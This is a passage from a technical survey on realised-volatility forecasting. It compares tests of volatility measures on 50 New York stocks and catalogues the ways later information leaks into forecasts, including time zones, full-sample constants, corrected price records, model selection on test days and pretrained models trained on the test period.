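The proof also assumes that price movements within the day are independent of volatility, which is doubtful for stocks. Bowers and Heaton relaxed this assumption in simulations and found that doing so had no important effect.

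To compare mean squared errors, the new statistic adds the difference between the two measures' squared biases, estimated with an unbiased proxy. Only the proxy's average matters for this step, so errors that it shares with a measure on the same day do not distort the comparison, and noise in the proxy reduces power only slightly. With the next-day method, the proxy's noise enters every day's loss difference. In the example with A and B, the new statistic would need about 200 days to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, compared with 520 for the next-day method.

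Bowers and Heaton measured the gain in simulations of 500 days. For one moderate difference in error variance, their test at the 5 per cent level detected the difference in 74 per cent of samples. The next-day method detected it in 33 per cent with squared error and in 29 per cent with QLIKE. When they made the proxy's error four times as large, their test still detected the difference in 72 per cent of samples, but the next-day method with squared error detected it in only 9 per cent. The gap is due only to a difference in power, because the simulated volatility had no tendency to return to an average and so satisfied Patton's assumption.

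### Fifty New York stocks

Their real data are one-second trade prices of 50 of the most liquid stocks on the New York Stock Exchange from 2010 to 2018. They compared 46 versions of six kinds of measure with five-minute realised variance for each stock, making 2,300 comparisons in all. Their correction for multiple testing keeps below 5 per cent the probability that more than a tenth of all findings are false. They used thirty-minute realised variance as the unbiased proxy.

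The table gives results with a tuning setting of 300, which for pre-averaging means a five-minute window. The middle columns show how many of the 50 stocks had a significantly lower mean squared error with a given measure than with five-minute realised variance. The last two columns show how many had a measure that was significantly higher or lower on average than the thirty-minute proxy.

| Measure | More accurate, new test (5% level) | More accurate, next-day test (10% level) | Too high | Too low |
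|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-averaging | 15 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Two-scale | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Multi-scale | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Realised kernel | 2 | 3 | 42 | 0 |
| Five-minute realised variance | – | – | 45 | 0 |

At the 5 per cent level, the next-day test showed no measure to be better than five-minute realised variance for any of the 50 stocks. At the 10 per cent level, its results were nearly the same as the new test's, and pre-averaging was again clearly the best measure. The agreement is reassuring because the two tests rely on different assumptions.

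The average of the pre-averaging estimates was close to that of the proxy for most stocks, whereas the benchmark, five-minute realised variance, was too high on average for 45 of the 50. Pre-averaging also had significantly smaller random error than the benchmark for 18 stocks. Even with the best setting, however, it was not significantly more accurate for 35 stocks. Sampling plain realised variance more often did not achieve the same improvement, as no other interval beat five minutes for more than three stocks.

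### Why the rankings differ

The two studies use different loss functions. If the true value is 1, measures of 0.9 and 1.1 have the same squared error, but their QLIKE losses are 0.0058 and 0.0044. QLIKE therefore favours five-minute realised variance, which tends to be slightly too high. The loss function cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Liu and colleagues also tried squared error and still found nothing that beat the benchmark, which they attributed to a lack of statistical power.

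The evidence from New York supports that explanation. On the same stocks, with squared error and the same correction for multiple testing, no measure was better at the 5 per cent level under Patton's statistic, while pre-averaging was better for 15 stocks under the new one. The random-walk assumption probably matters less, because relaxing the significance level alone brought the next-day results close to the new ones. The samples also differ. Liu and colleagues had only five US stocks, and their main proxy was the much noisier squared daily return.

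The 2015 study accurately reported its test results as "little evidence that anything beats five-minute realised variance", but this is weak support for the claim that nothing does. Researchers have often cited the study to justify using the five-minute measure without trying alternatives. Bowers and Heaton think that practice needs reconsidering, although they do not reject the measure itself. Their evidence comes from highly liquid stocks in one market and may not carry over to currencies, bonds or thinly traded shares.

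The two bias columns in the table matter more than the counts of wins for scoring forecasts, because a proxy's bias does more harm than its random error. The biases depend heavily on the settings. Pre-averaging was too low for 40 stocks with a ten-minute window instead of a five-minute one, and too high for 47 with the software's default setting. A researcher who chose the five-minute window after seeing these results would be choosing with hindsight, so a new asset needs its own check. The comparison of average levels suits this check because it requires only a thirty-minute measure that is close to unbiased, without assuming a random walk or anything about how noise arises.

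## How later information leaks into the forecast

A biased proxy damages the score. A leak damages the forecast, because prices from day t+1, which belong only in the score, reach x_t. Suppose a leak replaces a fraction λ of an honest forecast f with tomorrow's realised variance y, so that x = (1 − λ)f + λy. Then

x − y = (1 − λ)(f − y)

and every squared error shrinks by the factor (1 − λ)². If λ is 10 per cent, the average squared error falls by 19 per cent. If λ is only 3.3 per cent, it falls by 6.5 per cent, which is as much as HARQ gained over HAR on the Dow stocks. A leak that is easy to overlook in a forecasting program can therefore be as large as the improvements that researchers report. A more precise proxy does not help, since the theorem on proxies requires x_t to be fixed at the close of day t.

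Most leaks are less direct than this, and a few make the forecast worse.

### Where the day ends

The forecast origin must be specified as a time of day. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* sets it at 3:55 pm in New York, five minutes before the market closes, so that an option trader could still act on the forecast that day. Day t's realised variance is incomplete then, so the training data cannot include the pair with day t as its target, although a forecaster working after the close may use it. The predictors for day t must also stop at 3:55. Including that pair by mistake would hardly change coefficients estimated from 250 days. Using the whole day's realised variance as a predictor would probably matter more, because trading is often busy in the last five minutes.

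Time zones can cause larger errors. Tokyo's stock market closes at 3:30 pm, and in September New York opens seven hours later. If a researcher joins the two markets' data by calendar date, the Tokyo forecast issued on 24 September 2026 uses New York's realised variance for the same date, although that session had not begun when the forecast was issued. Tokyo's next close-to-close return includes the overnight price change, which partly reflects that New York session, so the forecast looks better than it was. Using same-date Tokyo data in a New York forecast is harmless, because Tokyo closes before New York opens. Converting every timestamp to one time zone exposes the error.

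The forecast and the outcome can also cover different 24-hour periods. Suppose a forecaster issues a currency forecast for Friday at midnight on Thursday night, but the evaluator measures Friday's volatility from Thursday noon to Friday noon. The forecaster's data then already include half of the outcome's 288 five-minute returns, which favours models that react strongly to the latest prices.

The choice of day boundary can change a forecast's measured accuracy even when no later information leaks in. Andersen and Bollerslev estimated their exchange-rate models on data that ended before the first day they forecast, yet moving the end of the day from noon to midnight GMT more than halved the R² against squared returns. Moving the boundary groups the same price changes into different daily returns. A researcher who changes the boundary and the model together cannot tell which one changed the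 result.

The same paper also points out that most earlier studies estimated their parameters on the same days they used to evaluate the forecasts. This leak would, if anything, raise R², but the published values were still low, so the noise in squared returns must have outweighed this effect.

### Constants estimated from the whole sample

Many forecasts depend on a constant that the researcher computes once, before forecasting starts. One example is the overnight scaling factor, which converts session variance into close-to-close variance. The numbers below are invented.

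| | Training days | Test days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of days | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Average realised variance in the session | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Average squared close-to-close return | 1.00 | 2.40 | 1.28 |
| Scaling factor | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

Overnight moves became more important in the test period, and nobody could have known this from the training days. Suppose the true close-to-close variance on a typical test day is 2.4. A GARCH model forecasts 2.1, and a HAR model correctly forecasts a session variance of 1.6. The next table shows losses in excess of a perfect forecast's.

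| Forecast | Value | Squared error | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, factor from the training days (1.25) | 2.00 | 0.160 | 0.018 |
| GARCH | 2.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| HAR, factor from all days (1.33) | 2.13 | 0.071 | 0.007 |

Under both losses, the HAR forecast does worse than GARCH when scaled by the training factor, but better when scaled by the factor from all days, which includes later information. This advantage is systematic because the factor from all days always lies between the training and test factors, so it is closer to the test factor than the training factor is. If the evaluator also multiplied the proxy by 1.33, the proxy would average 2.13 and the forecast that uses later information would look perfect.

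Chang uses the scaling factor only in the proxy. The forecast instead relies on the constant ξ of the measurement equation, which Chang re-estimates at each step from data up to that point.

Estimates of time-of-day patterns can leak later information in the same way. Volatility is usually higher near the open and the close than at midday, so a forecaster may divide each intraday return by the typical size for its time of day before looking for jumps. Estimating the pattern from the whole sample changes almost nothing if the pattern is stable. But if it shifts, for instance because an exchange extends its hours, the estimate brings information about the new pattern into forecasts made before the change.

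A jump threshold set at a percentile of all returns in the sample can bias the result in either direction. A crisis near the end raises the threshold, so jumps in the calm early years are classified as ordinary movements. Liu and colleagues avoid this by setting each day's threshold from the previous day's bipower variation. Choosing the sampling interval that forecast best over the whole sample also leaks later information into the forecast, though the effect is probably mild when there are few candidates.

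Outlier filters often compare each price with the prices before and after it. At 11 am this is harmless, because the later prices still come before the close. For the last prices of the day, the later prices may come from the next morning. Smoothing the daily series can be much worse. If a forecaster replaces each day's realised variance with the average of the day before, the day itself and the day after, a regression of tomorrow's realised variance on this average, RV_t and RV_{t−1} fits exactly, because tomorrow's value equals three times the average minus RV_t and RV_{t−1}.

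The same problem is harder to see in more elaborate methods. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that a wavelet method for splitting a series into slow and fast components makes each component depend on later values. Its remedy is to repeat the decomposition at every forecast origin, using only the data available by then.

Clipping forecasts can leak later information if the limits come from the full sample. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* limits every forecast to the range of volatility over the previous 1,000 days, then repeats the comparison with limits from the full sample, including the test period. QLIKE relative to log-HAR changed by more than 0.004 for only one of the 17 models, Toto. Its one-day ratio rose from 1.169 to 1.215, so the leak made Toto look worse, probably because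 the full-sample range is wider and lets through more of its extreme forecasts.

A researcher can check for all these leaks by deleting everything after the close of day t, running the whole procedure again from the raw prices, and comparing the new x_t with the old one. The two should be identical, apart from any randomness in the estimation. Repeating this for a few dozen dates, including some just before large market moves, will catch most leaks.

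*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) tested five kinds of leak on eight classification datasets, scoring models by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model separates two classes. Encoding categories by their average outcome over all the data, including test cases, raised the score by 2.42 percentage points. Choosing predictors by their relation to the outcome over all the data raised it by 1.93 points, and letting copies of test cases into the training data raised it by 1.52. The leaks that raised scores most used the outcome or reused observations. The experiment was not about forecasting, but it suggests that forecasters should probably worry more about predictors picked for their fit on test days than about a slightly wrong average.

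### Prices corrected afterwards

Data vendors cancel mistaken trades and repair records, sometimes days later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a faulty trade makes one five-minute price 5 per cent too low on a day with a true realised variance of 1. The fall and the recovery add about 25 each, so the forecaster computes a realised variance of about 51 at the close. With the HAR coefficients estimated for the S&P 500, the extra 50 raises the next day's forecast by about 17. A researcher who downloads the repaired record a year later gets a forecast without this error, and therefore a better score than anyone could have achieved on the day.

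When a data vendor later corrects a faulty trade, the evaluation should use the corrected record, because the faulty trade doesn't reflect how much the price really varied. The forecast should use the record as it stood at the close, or a filter that would have caught the error by then. Saved copies of the data with their download dates let a researcher see what the vendor changed. Without them, the researcher can only ask the vendor whether and when it changes old records. Adjustments for share splits are mostly harmless, since they multiply all of a day's prices by the same number and leave the log returns within that day unchanged.

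### Choosing the winner on the test days

Trying many models and reporting the one with the best test score leaks information from the test period, even if each forecast uses only data available when it is made. Suppose 20 variants are no better or worse than the benchmark and their Diebold–Mariano statistics are independent. The chance that at least one looks significantly better, with a statistic beyond 1.96, is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. Variants of one model produce similar forecasts, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above the 2.5 per cent for a single variant.

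*Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* warns that a walk-forward test on historical data is still open to data mining, and divides the data into three parts. The forecaster uses the estimation set to estimate coefficients, the validation set to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty, and the test day only to score the forecast.

*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, which compares models on 50 assets, tunes its three machine-learning models once a year using only past data. It fits each candidate setting on the early part of the latest 1,000 days, scores it on the last 250, and uses the best setting for the next year. Tuned this way, the three models had average one-day-ahead QLIKE losses 5 to 17 per cent higher than log-HAR's. The best length of history for the pretrained models varied by model and horizon, but choosing it on the evaluation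 sample would have meant using the test data to set up the forecasts. The paper therefore gives each pretrained model 1,000 days, except one that accepts at most 512.

Later information can also leak in through the researcher's choice of model, and deleting later data from the program's input does not reveal this leak. A list of everything the researcher tried allows a correction for multiple testing. The cleanest check is to score the chosen model on days after the choice was made.

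A forecast that does well in every year may still be using later information. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) describes trading backtests in which the researchers switched on one timing violation at a time. The gains from the two most harmful violations were broadly positive across years, not concentrated in a few. A leak works every day, so it can produce the steady advantage that a reader would take as a sign of quality.

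### Models that trained on the test period

A pretrained model has two cut-off dates, one for its input history and one for its training data. Even if a researcher gives it only prices up to the close of day t, the forecast may come from parameters trained on data from later years.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, measured how training on future data affects forecasts of monthly stock market returns. They used five financial models, each available in versions trained up to successive year-ends, and gave every version the same return history. The valid version's training data ended in the December before the forecast period. When the models were trained on US stocks, versions whose data ended one to three years later had a higher average squared error than the valid version in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon for the US market. When they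 were trained on stocks worldwide, the later versions did slightly better at the median. A model can therefore break the timing rule without forecasting better. However, returns are much harder to predict than volatility, so the result may not carry over to volatility forecasts.

*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, which covers 50 assets, provides the best direct evidence for volatility. Most of its nine pretrained models have no published end date for their training data, but a model cannot have learned from days after its weight file last changed. The paper compares each model's QLIKE before and after that date with the average of four econometric models, which learn only from the previous 1,000 days. If the pretrained models had benefited from training on the test period, their QLIKE would worsen relative to that average after the date. None of the 27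 tests, for nine models at three horizons, was significant at the 5 per cent level, and the largest t-statistic in the direction of a leak was 1.61.

The test has limited power. A model's file may last have been changed long after its training data end, so some of the "before" days may also fall after the training data end, and TimesFM 2.5 had only 83 trading days after its file date. Tiny Time Mixers, the only pretrained model that beat log-HAR at every horizon, had a one-day QLIKE 2.0 per cent below log-HAR's before its file date and 0.5 per cent above it afterwards. The change was not significant relative to the four control models, but a lead this small would be hard to confirm or dismiss with 250 days.

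Such a check needs control models. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found that rainfall data from after the model's release were easier to forecast than older data from the same gauges. The difference was about twice the gap between gauges in the training data and gauges outside it. A plain before-and-after comparison would mostly have measured changes in the rainfall.

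One study compared rain gauges in the Chronos models' training files with nearby gauges that were not in them, over the same years. After adjusting for difficulty, any advantage from having seen a gauge was below 5.2 per cent of the models' training loss. When exact copies of series were planted in the training data, most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures before the copies had a detectable effect, and one showed no effect after 320. The study estimates that Chronos's original training showed each day of the rainfall records about once. These results make memorisation of a single series unlikely, but they don't rule out that a lead of 1 or 2 per cent comes from having seen the data, because the bound is about 5 per cent and applies to the training loss rather than QLIKE.

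Later information can also leak in through related assets, because many become turbulent together. A model that was never trained on a particular stock may have been trained on others from March 2020. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls this indirect leakage, and tests it on metro data by training a model with and without related series that overlap the test period. The average error changed by about 12 per cent, according to Yang and colleagues. A list of the training series would not reveal such a leak unless it also gave their dates.

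Methods for detecting from outside whether a model has already seen the test data are still unreliable. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, briefly retrain a model on a dataset and check whether it improves unusually fast while its main parameters change little, which suggests that the model has seen the data before. On the rainfall records, however, Yang and colleagues found that the parameter changes measured by such a method did not separate seen from unseen gauges, though they did pick out the planted copies. Training a model from scratch on data that end before the test period avoids the question but takes much more computing.

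### When each quantity became known

For each quantity in a forecast, the forecaster should be able to state when it became known, and that time must not be later than the forecast origin.

| Quantity in the forecast | When it became known |
|---|---|
| Today's realised measure | At the last price it uses |
| Data from another market | At that market's close, converted to a common clock |
| Regression coefficients | At the close of the last target day in the training pairs |
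| Scaling factors, time-of-day patterns, jump thresholds and clipping limits | At the close of the last day used to estimate them |
| Filtered or smoothed values | At the latest price that the filter uses |
| Price records | When the vendor last changed them |
| Choice of model, settings and sampling interval | At the close of the last day whose score influenced the choice |
| Parameters of a pretrained model | At the end of its training data or, if that is unpublished, no later than the last change to its weight file |
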